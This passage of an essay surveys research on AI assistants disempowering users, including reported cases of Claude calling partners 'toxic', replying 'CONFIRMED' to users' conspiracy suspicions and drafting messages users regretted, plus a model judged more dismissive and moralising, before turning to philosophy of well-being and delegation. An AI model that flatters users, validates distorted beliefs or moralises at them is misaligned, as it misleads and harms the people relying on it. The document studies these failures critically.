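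Other users asked Claude to judge the people in their lives. After hearing only the user's side, Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. Users asked "am I wrong" and seldom disputed the answer.

A much smaller group addressed Claude by titles such as "Master" or "daddy" and asked permission for basic decisions. Some of these conversations may have been role play. Another group of users depended heavily on Claude and asked it, for example, whether to shower or eat first.

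Distorted beliefs tended to build up during a conversation. For example, a user might suggest that colleagues were watching him, Claude would reply "CONFIRMED", and he would then suggest a larger conspiracy. Claude mostly agreed with what users already suspected and seldom invented the false claims itself.

Some users who sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted later regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". By contrast, most of those who had acted on false beliefs, for example by ending a relationship, still held those beliefs.

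Anthropic attributes the problem to "people voluntarily ceding" their agency "and Claude obliging rather than redirecting", and concludes that users are not passive victims of manipulation. This supports the idea that people give up their judgement because using the machine is easier, and most users did ask for the scripts and verdicts they got. But a company has an interest in an explanation that puts much of the responsibility on its customers. A user who asks for an honest opinion and gets flattery has not chosen to be misled. If knowing that Claude tends to agree with people would have changed his decision, his case is closer to manipulation than to convenience, even if nobody intended to manipulate him.

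Some users also had few alternatives, though they may still have chosen Claude freely. About a quarter of those who relied heavily on Claude had no working support from other people. In a later study, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), some people said they had turned to AI because they could not get or afford a professional.

### Why users' approval is a problem

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't theirs, but above average when users had adopted false beliefs.

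So people seem to like these conversations at the time, and to change their minds only if they notice that something has gone wrong. But the ratings don't prove this, because users choose which conversations to rate and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Someone in distress may also be grateful for any help.

Experiments avoid some of these problems. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic (flattering or overly agreeable) replies as better and put more trust in the AI that gave them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic AI, a neutral one and a challenging one, then chose one to keep talking to. Of these people, 54.6% picked the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance.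 They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

This matters because developers use people's preferences to train assistants. In a common method, people compare replies, and developers use their choices to train a second AI, called a preference model, to predict which reply people will prefer. The assistant then learns to write replies that this model scores highly.

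Suppose Graham asks an AI assistant whether to leave his wife. The assistant could say that she is manipulative and he should go, or it could ask what he still values in the marriage. If users tend to prefer verdicts, a preference model trained on their ratings will score the first reply higher, and the assistant will learn to give more verdicts. People who get used to verdicts may then ask for them more often, and their approval becomes data for the next round of training. That data mostly leaves out regret, because if Graham leaves his wife and is sorry a year later, he is unlikely to go back and change his rating.

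Something similar already happened in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said it had made several changes, including training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed these changes together had weakened the part of training that kept flattery in check.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies would discourage disempowering ones. They had an AI write 360 conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies, such as confirming a dubious belief. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and the researchers selected the reply the preference model rated highest from increasingly large sets of these. The proportion of selected replies that were disempowering barely changed as the sets grew. It would have fallen if the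 preference model had disfavoured such replies.

This preference model would therefore leave the problem about as bad as it was, which is better than users' ratings alone would suggest. The result is uncertain, because the AI that judged the replies sometimes approved of advice it had marked as disempowering elsewhere when the reply merely added something like "but you know best".

### The rise during 2025

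In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had come out shortly before, but the rate climbed over several months instead of jumping at their release. Users were also discussing personal topics more, but this cannot fully explain the increase because the rate rose within those topics too.

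Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause of the rise. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started rating conversations. The rise could also be a side effect of better models. If users have fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about, other kinds of conversation will make up a larger share of what they rate, even if no more of them take place.

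*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that individual users become more dependent on AI over time. The study followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024 and found that individuals changed their habits very little. Users as a group changed about three times as much, mainly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. If the same is true of Claude, the rise would have come more from changes in who was using it than from individuals growing more dependent. But the study measured things like message length and type of task, and someone could keep asking the same kinds of question while thinking less about the answers.

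Sharma and colleagues cannot settle this because they looked at each conversation separately. A user who asked for one script in December might have been asking for scripts every day since March, or might never have asked again. Their data also cover only Claude, whose users and behaviour may differ from those of other assistants. Two of the four authors wrote the paper as Anthropic researchers and might have been inclined to play down the harm. The other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment* and might have been inclined to find it.

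### Other chatbots and longer records

Researchers outside the AI companies have studied conversations with other assistants, although none has repeated the same analysis. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) covers 489,283 exchanges with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. When an assistant gave an answer that could be checked, users questioned or disputed it in their next message 28.7% of the time, and otherwise carried on without visibly checking it.

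Users may have looked up the answer elsewhere, already known that it was right, or not cared much about it, so the 71% figure does not show how often they surrendered their judgement. Users also had little to check in the conversation itself. About 32% of the checkable answers appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.3% included a written-out web address.

The users were also unusual. Some had chosen to publish their conversations, and others had agreed to share theirs in return for free access to a chatbot. Hicke and Tomlinson found that the second group contains far too many heavy, skilled users to represent ordinary people, who might check a chatbot's answers more or less often.

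*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses records of the same people over many conversations, which Sharma and colleagues lacked. It covers 391,562 messages from 19 people whose use of chatbots had reportedly harmed them psychologically. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after messages that expressed romantic interest or friendship.

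These 19 people were not typical, since many came from a support group and the researchers left out records that showed no delusions. The records therefore can't be used to estimate how often chatbots cause such harm, or to tell whether these people would have become deluded anyway. But they contain the same pattern that Sharma and colleagues found in Claude's conversations, in which a user voices a suspicion and the chatbot agrees.

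### What Anthropic has changed

In spring 2026 Anthropic examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their personal lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. Users objected to what Claude said more often in conversations about relationships, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users objected, compared with 9% where they did not. So a user who argues with an assistant has not necessarily kept their own judgement. A husband might reject a fair question about his own behaviour, add more detail about his wife's, and get the verdict he wanted.

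Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial conversations about relationships for training. One copy of Claude wrote replies, and another graded them against the company's written principles for how Claude should behave. To test the new models, the company had them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic does not claim that the new training caused the improvement, because much else changed between the two models.

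Less flattery would probably reduce distorted beliefs, since Claude produced most of them by agreeing with users. It would do less to reduce the use of scripts, because an assistant can tell Graham frankly that he has treated his wife badly and still write the whole apology for him. Anthropic says that reducing sycophancy is "necessary but not sufficient".

The company now also scores new models on whether they support users' independent decisions. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes about 4,100 test sessions per model, in which one AI plays the user and another grades the result. Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than earlier models, but it did worse than Opus 5 at supporting users' autonomy. It was also more dismissive or moralising than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and this could drive people towards an assistant that simply agrees with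 them.

Simulated users can't show how an assistant's advice affects people's lives, such as whether someone loses a marriage or regrets a message a month later. Anthropic has suggested studying these effects by interviewing people after they have asked Claude for guidance. Researchers could ask them whether they followed the advice, whom they would otherwise have asked, and whether the decision still seems to be their own.

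## Why a good life might need one's own judgement and skill

Suppose Graham tells an interviewer a year later that he followed the assistant's advice, is glad he stayed with his wife, and feels the decision was his own. Suppose too that the assistant never misleads or flatters him, never breaks down, and advises him well for the rest of his life. Most of the dangers described so far would not arise. Whether Graham would still have lost something depends on what makes a life go well, which philosophers have argued about since ancient Greece.

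### Pleasure, desire and the objective list

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit divided theories of well-being into hedonism, desire-satisfaction theories and objective-list theories. Philosophers still use his classification.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure and less pain. For them, judgement and skill are only ways of getting pleasant experiences, so no delegation is bad in itself, though they can still regret delegation that takes away a pleasure. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls suggested that people generally enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more when the activity is more complex, so someone who can play both chess and draughts will usually prefer chess. If Rawls was right, a man who loves cooking loses a pleasure when an automated kitchen replaces his own cooking. But for a hedonist, any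 hobby he enjoyed as much would fully make up for the loss.

On desire-satisfaction theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. These theories give her a reason not to hand over a task only if she wants to do it herself. A machine that finds more of her patients' tumours gives Ruth what she wants if she wants them found, but not if she wants to be the one who finds them.

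Parfit saw a problem with adding up satisfied desires. He imagined someone offering to addict you to a drug that gives no pleasure but makes you want another dose every morning, with a free supply for life. You would have thousands more satisfied desires, but few people would think their lives had improved. Similarly, an assistant that made Graham need its advice and then always supplied it would satisfy many of his desires without clearly improving his life. Parfit's solution was to count only people's preferences about their lives as a whole, and most people would prefer a life without the addiction. This solution works for Graham if he has a view about how much of his life he wants to run himself, but he may never have thought about it.

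Objective-list theorists believe that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Typical lists include knowledge, friendship, achievement and autonomy. A machine can provide some goods, such as health, but it can't have a friendship on someone's behalf. These theorists therefore object to some delegation, though they can accept a loss of autonomy in return for enough of something else on the list. Critics ask who decides what goes on the list.

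*Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes that AI should promote human flourishing as well as avoid harm. It does not choose a single theory of flourishing, but combines elements from the different theories. This is sensible when the theories agree, as they do that Graham's cancer should be cured. But they disagree about whether an assistant should write Graham's apology to his wife or make him write it himself, so the assistant's designer has to choose between the two.

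### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick argues against hedonism by imagining a machine that can give people any experience they like. Someone who plugged in could believe she was writing a great novel while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to actually do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it.

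Felipe De Brigard (2010) suspected that people refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine partly because they prefer the life they already have. He told students that they were already in the machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay. When he said that in reality they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50% stayed, and when he said that they were prisoners, 87% did. If people cared about reality as much as Nozick supposed, far more of them should have chosen to leave the machine for the life in Monaco.

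Dan Weijers (2014) tried to remove the attachment altogether by asking about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in such a machine. Although 84% of Weijers's participants refused the machine in Nozick's original version, 55% thought the stranger would do best to choose it.

These results weaken the argument but do not defeat it. About half of De Brigard's students wanted to leave a life they knew for one they had heard nothing about, which is hard to explain if they care only about experience. But people may choose reality for reasons other than their own well-being, such as a duty to their children, so hedonism would not be refuted even if everyone chose it.

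The experience machine is also a poor model of delegation to AI, because Ruth's system finds real tumours in real patients. A closer match is the "result machine", which Nozick imagined a page later and which produces in the world whatever a person would have produced. He was most disturbed by such machines' "living of our lives for us". He gave little argument for this, and people clearly welcome some help that changes what they can do. In a study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018), about 29% of people said they would plug into the experience machine, but about 89% said they would take a pill that made them function better in the real world. Someone persuaded by Nozick would therefore object only when the result machine did something that she valued doing herself.

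### Wisdom that exists only in use

Aristotle's view that flourishing is an activity gives a reason why doing might matter more than results. He pointed out that nobody would call a man happy if he had excellent qualities but slept all his life. Similarly, the crowns at the Olympic Games go to those who compete, not to the strongest people in the crowd.

The activity Aristotle had in mind includes practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for and to act on it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes it as a trained way of seeing that helps a person, for example, to balance courage against recklessness where no rule settles how. People acquire it by practice, as they learn to build by building. Aristotle also distinguished doing what a just person would do from doing it as a just person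 does, which requires knowing what one is doing and choosing it for its own sake. If an assistant tells Graham to apologise and he reads out its words, his wife may get exactly the apology she deserves, but the assistant cannot be wise on his behalf.

This isn't a case against all delegation. Aristotle, who defended slavery, remarked that if shuttles could weave by themselves, master craftsmen would not need assistants and masters would not need slaves. He thought that manual work got in the way of a good life, so he would probably have been pleased to hand the weaving to a machine. A follower of Aristotle would want Graham to keep the decisions about how to live.

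The philosopher Shannon Vallor extended this view to modern technology in a 2015 paper on what she called moral deskilling. She argued that moral skills, such as noticing that someone is hurt or knowing when to show mercy, depend on repeated practice and can fade or never develop if machines take over the situations in which people practise them. One of her examples is a soldier who never decides whether to fire and so has no chance to learn restraint. Vallor also thought technology could improve moral skills, and the trial in which people became better at responding with empathy after AI feedback supports this. Nobody has yet shown that delegating to machines weakens moral skills. The studies of radiology, colonoscopy and coding concern technical skills, and moral skills may be harder to lose, because people who use AI at work still deal with colleagues and children every day.

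Wood and Rebera also write about soldiers but are less worried about machines. They argue that people can responsibly use opaque systems if they have good character, well-developed judgement and some knowledge of what the system does. In their example, a security system flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a human reviewing the footage sees no weapon. This leaves open Vallor's question of how the next reviewer will develop that judgement if the system has made the first assessment for as long as she has worked there.

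They also claim that machines lack this kind of judgement because nobody can reduce it to rules, and that if anyone could, programmers would already have put the rules into a machine. That is not convincing about systems that learn from examples, which can recognise tumours without anyone having written down rules for doing so. But the Aristotelian argument doesn't depend on the claim, because Graham would not be exercising judgement by obeying the assistant even if it judged better than anyone alive.

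### Abilities that people need not use

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum draws on Aristotle but does not say that everyone should live as he recommended. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she lists ten central capabilities, things that people should be able to do or be. They include health, play, relationships with others and practical reason, by which she means being able to form a view of what is good and to think critically about how to plan one's life.

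Nussbaum holds that the political goal is for people to have these capabilities, whether or not they use them. A fasting person and a starving person eat equally little, but the fasting person can choose to eat. Nussbaum would object only to delegation that leaves people unable to take the task back, so she would accept Graham's letting an assistant plan his year as long as he could plan it himself.

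A capability in Nussbaum's full sense requires both a developed ability and circumstances in which to use it. Ruth could lose her capability to read scans by forgetting how, or because every hospital refuses to let her do it. Not every lost skill would count as the loss of a central capability, because Nussbaum's list of those does not include skills like radiology. But it does include being able to exercise practical reason at work. A case manager who would risk her job by departing from an algorithm's prediction lacks that capability, however skilled she is.

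The distinction between having an ability and using it works best for things like the right to vote, which a citizen keeps even after not voting for twenty years. Skills often fade without use, and the ability to think critically about one's life might fade too. Nussbaum partly allows for this. She thinks governments should require children to use their abilities, as compulsory schooling does. She also thinks some capabilities matter so much to the others that a government may sometimes promote their use among adults. If people needed regular practice to remain able to plan their own lives, her view would give governments a reason to encourage that practice, which would bring it closer to Aristotle's.

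### What psychologists say people need

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from the 1970s onwards, makes the testable claim that everyone needs autonomy, competence and relatedness to thrive. Autonomy here means acting willingly and endorsing what one does, competence means being effective, and relatedness means feeling close to other people.

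The theory grew out of experiments on rewards. Deci (1971) had students solve puzzles with wooden blocks and paid some of them a dollar for each solution. Once the payments stopped, those students spent less of their free time on the puzzles than before, as if being paid had made the puzzles feel like work. Deci, Ryan and Richard Koestner (1999) combined 128 experiments and found that expected rewards of this kind generally reduced people's later interest in a task, while praise tended to increase it. An earlier analysis by Judy Cameron and David Pierce (1994) had found little harm from rewards overall, and the two groups argued for years about which experiments to include.

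Surveys provide more direct evidence about well-being. Beiwen Chen and colleagues (2015) questioned 1,051 young adults in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. In all four countries, those who felt more autonomous, competent and close to others also reported greater well-being, regardless of how much they said they wanted these things. This is some evidence against the idea that autonomy, competence and closeness to others are just Western preferences rather than needs. But the participants rated both how well these needs were met and their own well-being, and cheerful people may give high ratings to everything.

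An experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (1999) complicates the claim about autonomy. They gave American children word puzzles and either let them choose which kind to do or told them that someone else had chosen. White children did best when they chose for themselves, but Asian American children did best when they believed their mothers had chosen. Deci and Ryan's supporters reply that a child can be autonomous in their sense without choosing for herself, because she can wholeheartedly accept her mother's choice.

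That reply saves the theory but leaves it with far fewer grounds for objecting to AI. Graham can wholeheartedly accept an assistant's choice too. The theory therefore gives reason to object when delegation leaves people feeling controlled, useless or lonely, but not when they feel willing and capable. People can also feel capable without being so. Shaw and Nave's chatbot users, for example, would probably have scored higher on a questionnaire about competence even when the chatbot had misled them.

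### What is left to achieve

In November 2019, three and a half years after losing to AlphaGo, Lee Sedol retired from professional Go. He told reporters that even if he became the best player in the world, he would not be at the top.

Philosophers have tried to say what such a person loses. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, examines an argument that John Danaher and Sven Nyholm published in 2021. They hold that achievement is an important part of what makes work meaningful, and that four things affect how much of an achievement something is:

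- how valuable the result is
- how far the person caused it
- what it cost her in effort and commitment
- whether she did it voluntarily

Suppose that Ruth once saved a patient's life by spotting a tiny tumour that two colleagues had missed, a skill that took her twenty years of training. Now an AI system finds the tumour and she clicks "approve". The patient benefits just as much, but Ruth has contributed little and made almost no effort. Danaher and Nyholm call this an achievement gap. They think people lose less when they direct a machine than when they only maintain it or follow its instructions, as a warehouse worker does when an algorithm plans her route between the shelves.

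This objection applies only to handing over the difficult or valuable part of a job. It also doesn't imply that harder is always better. A surgeon who operated with one hand would make her work more difficult without achieving more. If reading scans by eye becomes a worse way to find tumours, Ruth can't preserve her achievement by continuing to read them that way.

Scripter accepts that automation will create some gaps but doubts that workers will have fewer chances of achievement overall. They would have fewer only if automation destroyed more chances than it created, and Danaher and Nyholm do not settle that economic question. Ruth, for example, might use her free afternoons to work out why one rare cancer is so often missed. Scripter also finds warehouse picking an odd example of a threatened achievement. He thinks the worker has instead lost autonomy, because she now has to obey an algorithm.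 He is right, since letting her choose her own route could restore much of what she lost, even though finding a box would still be no great accomplishment.

Scripter also reports Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther's argument that full automation would take away the point of trying. A person can't seriously set out to find tumours if a machine will find them all first. This fits Lee's case better than any account of delegation does, because he never let a machine choose a move for him. The existence of a better player was enough to spoil the game for him. Other professionals kept playing and improved, so having a better player around does not spoil the game for everyone.

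### The mathematicians' protest

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published a declaration about AI. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that it appeared a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, posted the full text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

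The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good test of progress because it required new ideas. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying those ideas until a student could learn them from a textbook. When an AI company solves such a problem to show how good its model is and rushes to announce the answer, mathematicians get the answer but may not get new ideas or the discussion that makes them easier to learn. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false verdicts faster and faster could "destroy fertile ground". They add that supervisors often give students problems mainly to develop the students' skills.

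In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. This led him to look at the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61, which differ by 12, 18 and 24, which in turn differ by 6. He discovered that repeatedly taking differences of $n$th powers always leads to the constant $n!$ (for cubes, $3 \times 2 \times 1 = 6$). He made no progress on Fermat's Last Theorem, but when he later studied the topic, he understood it much better for having played with it. If a machine had given him the proof at 11, he would have been spared the effort but would have learned much less.

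Even so, Gowers would not sign. Some mathematicians solve problems mainly in order to understand, while others, including Gowers, seek understanding mainly in order to solve problems. He did not want to tell the second group that their temperament was wrong. The declaration also offers them little comfort, since AI threatens the part of mathematics they care about most. Gowers has felt some of this himself. His research group in Cambridge had tried to make computers find proofs by studying how people find them, but language models succeeded without the group's insights. He still considers the study worthwhile.

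Other critics appear in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". He says that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested, and that nobody mourns the skill of working out a ship's longitude now that satellites do it. The first point is fair, but the second assumes that mathematicians mainly want answers, which the medallists deny. Sailors wanted to know where they were and had no special wish to understand longitude. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but objects that universities have for decades rewarded mathematicians for producing papers. He writes that it would be strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for being good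 at it.

The medallists object to a race for answers, but they do not ask mathematicians to stop using AI, which they say could deepen and speed up real understanding. Their argument applies to any work that people do partly to learn from it, such as a student's essay. It has much less force for work in which only the result matters. When a radiologist checks a scan for a tumour, for example, few patients would put her learning ahead of an accurate diagnosis.

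### Having more and being more

*Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, or formal letter of papal teaching, is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. Its themes include the technocratic paradigm, the danger of having more without being more, and human limits and dependence. The first two have a long history in Catholic thought.

In *Laudato Si'* (2015), Pope Francis described the technocratic paradigm as a habit of treating everything as material to master and control (paragraph 106). He thought it had become so dominant that people could hardly live without technology's resources, or use them without adopting this way of thinking (paragraph 108). Someone who thinks this way would ask how quickly an assistant could settle the question of Graham's marriage without asking whether a marriage is the kind of thing to settle quickly.

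The contrast between having and being goes back at least to Paul VI's *Populorum Progressio* (1967), which describes people's desire to do, know and have more in order to be more (paragraph 6). John Paul II added in *Sollicitudo Rei Socialis* (1987) that possessions do not improve a person unless they help that person mature (paragraph 28). With a perfect assistant, Graham could have better letters, plans and decisions without becoming wiser or kinder. This argument is close to Aristotle's, and an atheist could accept it.

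The idea that human limits have value is harder to share. Christians have traditionally seen people as creatures who receive their lives from God, and so do not regard every weakness as a fault for engineers to remove. An illness can teach patience, and not knowing what to do can lead someone to ask a friend. But almost nobody thinks that Graham should have kept his tumour to improve his character. Anyone who argues that limits have value has to explain which ones are worth keeping, and believers and unbelievers may disagree about which those are.

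Christians also have a more favourable view of dependence than most philosophers of autonomy. If everyone depends on God and on other people, Graham has not failed by needing help with his marriage. A Christian should worry that he might stop needing his brother, his priest and his wife because the assistant is always available. On this view, delegation is bad when it replaces relationships or involves treating people as problems to solve. The Church does not object to technology as such, and *Laudato Si'* (paragraph 102) celebrates technology's contributions to medicine.

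### Whose idea of a good life?

Many philosophers, mathematicians and popes think a good life requires using one's own judgement, but their agreement is suspect because they all make their living by judgement. John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, because people who know both kinds of life prefer the one that uses their higher faculties. But the people he relied on to compare the two were mostly people like himself. A woman who has cleaned offices at night for thirty years may not mind handing her skill over to a machine, and may find it insulting to hear that her life will be poorer without it.

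Cowen (2026), in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, expects that fewer economists will carry economic ways of thinking in their heads once an AI can supply the right answer. He finds this disturbing, though he still expects AI to bring enormous benefits to economics. He also admits that much of his personal status depends on those ways of thinking. His admission is a reason not to take experts' distress as a measure of what everyone else would lose, but it doesn't show that his unease is mistaken.

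Defenders of judgement and skill can reply that the objection relies on too narrow an idea of both. In *The Mind at Work* (2004), the education researcher Mike Rose described the thinking involved in jobs often called unskilled. His mother, a waitress, kept a dozen orders in her head, noticed which customers were getting impatient and planned each trip across the room to do several things at once. People with little education also have to decide whether to forgive a brother or how to look after a dying parent. If anything, it is condescending to assume that cleaners would be happy to let a machine decide such things for them.

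This is a good reply to the charge that only intellectuals care about using their minds, but it does not show that everybody should care. The cleaner might keep the decisions about her family, hand over every other task she can, and spend the time watching television with her sister. A follower of Aristotle can say that her life lacks something while admitting that it has gained a great deal. Nussbaum does not have to say that it lacks anything, provided that the cleaner could have chosen otherwise. This makes Nussbaum's view the easiest of these to defend as a basis for public policy.

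Money also affects who is free to worry about delegation. Graham can choose between an assistant and a second surgeon, but someone with less money may have only the assistant. People with nobody else to ask would lose the most from a rule that made assistants refuse personal questions to protect users' judgement.

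## Whether a machine could meet those requirements

Someone can agree with Aristotle that people have to do their own living and still welcome advanced AI. Machines could take over the chores and leave people free for activities worth doing for their own sake. An assistant that Graham had relied on for years might count as part of his mind, so that its judgement would be his. Or it could behave like a good teacher and sometimes refuse to help. The main reason for doubt is that some abilities a good life needs may last only as long as people use them.

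### A life of games

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defended the grasshopper in Aesop's fable, who played all summer while the ant worked. The Marginalian (2026) quotes his argument that work is "self-defeating in principle". A prudent person gives up something good, such as leisure, only when she must to get something better, such as survival, and she tries to eliminate these sacrifices. If she succeeded, she would have no work left. Suits thought people in her position would play games.

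Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could get the ball into the hole most easily by carrying it there, but she accepts the rule against this because without it she would not be playing golf. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine is not playing a game, since he would rather have the machine. By this definition, many kinds of work could become games. One of his utopians can order a house by telepathy but builds it by carpentry because that takes more skill.

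In his half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*, Thomas Hurka explains why this might be worth doing. He thinks difficult activities are good in themselves, partly because they combine many steps into one achievement. In his example, someone reaches a main goal through two intermediate goals, and each of those through two smaller ones. Each goal scores one point, plus one for every goal below it that served as a means to it. The four smallest goals score 1 each, the two intermediate ones 3 each and the main one 7, for a total of 17. Seven unconnected successes would score only 7, and reaching the main goal by pressing a button might score just 1.

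Hurka rejects Suits's view that games are the supreme good. He argues that freeing a nation from oppression is a greater achievement than winning an equally difficult chess tournament, because the result matters. People in Suits's utopia could perform every step of farming or medicine, but they would miss the good of actually feeding or curing anyone, since a button could do both. Hurka still thinks utopia might be better overall. He compares the loss of that good to the absence of compassion for real pain in a world without pain. Nobody would preserve pain to make compassion possible, and for the same reason we shouldn't leave tumours undetected to give Ruth something to do.

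John Danaher, who helped develop the argument about achievement gaps, would welcome a world like Suits's. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that work is bad for most people most of the time and that we should hasten its end. He also thinks that automation outside work threatens to block achievement, make the world harder to understand, monopolise attention, manipulate people, and turn them into passive recipients of whatever machines provide. People could try to keep up by merging with machines, but he prefers a "Virtual Utopia" in which they withdraw into worlds built for other pursuits.

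In a chapter from the same year, *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, Danaher describes these pursuits as games and adds that a game must be trivial, meaning that winning it serves no larger purpose. The skills and friendships people form while playing are still real. A furniture maker who doesn't have to sell her tables can make each one as well as she knows how. Danaher replies to people who would rather go on curing diseases that they may have a duty to stop if machines do it better, just as it would be wrong to insist on driving when a driverless car is safer for everyone else.

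Danaher also argues that idleness would make people more autonomous, because employers and markets would no longer dictate how they live. That depends on who controls the machines and who pays for everyone's food. Danaher assumes that everybody shares fairly in what automation produces, but the scenario of gradual disempowerment gives reason to doubt this. A gamer who no longer has a boss is still subject to domination if his income depends on a government that has no need of him.

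Christopher Yorke raises another objection, that Suits's utopia is unintelligible. Danaher examines it at length on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018). Yorke holds that nobody can say which games would satisfy people who lacked nothing, so nobody can know whether such a life would be good. People still play chess even though machines play it better, but those people also have jobs, children and illnesses, so their example doesn't show what a life with little except games would be like.

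### Purposes when nothing needs doing

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) takes the problem further by imagining a "post-instrumental" world in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), in a review of the book, explains that Bostrom considers the loss of jobs a fairly superficial problem, which a good culture of leisure could solve. In the deeper version of the problem, hobbies lose their point too. Nobody has to exercise or study, because tiny robots condition people's bodies while they sleep and an AI can put knowledge directly into their brains.

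In the 2024 Clearer Thinking interview *The path to utopia*, Bostrom compares the things people have to do, such as earning the rent and brushing their teeth, to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts in shape. Without these tasks, people might become "contented pleasure blobs". He thinks pleasure alone would be worth more than most people admit, and that people could also appreciate beauty and truth. They could also create artificial purposes by setting themselves a goal and limiting how they may reach it, as golfers do.

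Some people will object that such purposes are arbitrary, since a person who invents a goal can drop it whenever it becomes tiresome. Bostrom answers that even in utopia people could have purposes they did not invent. Suppose A wants B's wishes to be satisfied, and B wishes that A would do something himself. A then has a real reason to do it, and he can't delegate it to a machine, because then B would not get what she wants.

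Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes a version in which one person pledges to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, and calls solutions of this kind "a little gimmicky". The criticism fits the pledge. If the climb matters only because someone agreed to be sad, it would be kinder and safer to cancel the agreement. But wanting someone to do something isn't always a device for keeping them busy. The Independent reports another of Bostrom's examples, in which someone makes a gift by hand to express a feeling for a person he cares about. Whether or not he is short of things to do, the recipient wants to know that he thought of her and took trouble over the gift.

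Bostrom also expects religious rituals, traditions and the wishes of dead ancestors to give people tasks that only they can do. He calls such reasons "quiet values" and says they already exist, but few people notice them now because pain and injustice are so much more urgent. Many purposes that people already consider real also depend on somebody's wishes. For example, cooking a child's favourite dinner has a point even though the child could have had a different favourite.

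This answers the charge that all remaining purposes would be arbitrary, but it doesn't show that there would be enough non-arbitrary ones to fill a life. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* gives the example of parenting. If an AI nanny would bring up a child better, a father who insists on doing it himself may be putting his own need for purpose ahead of the child's good. He has a natural purpose in Bostrom's sense only if the child wants him in particular, and a child who grew up with the nanny might not.

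Some philosophers would also say that a life without useful work lacks meaning, however pleasant it is. Hammerton reports Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life has to produce something of value in the world. Bostrom asks why it is not enough to love and appreciate what is good, which people could do better in utopia than now. He also suggests that great pleasure and beauty could make up for a loss of meaning, but Hammerton points out that Bostrom does not defend any way of weighing them against meaning.

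### An assistant as part of one's mind

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, offer a different way to defend delegation. Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, hears about it too, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries and walks to the same place. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it. On their view, the notebook is part of his mind. They list four features that make his case so clear:

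- he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant
- he can get the information easily
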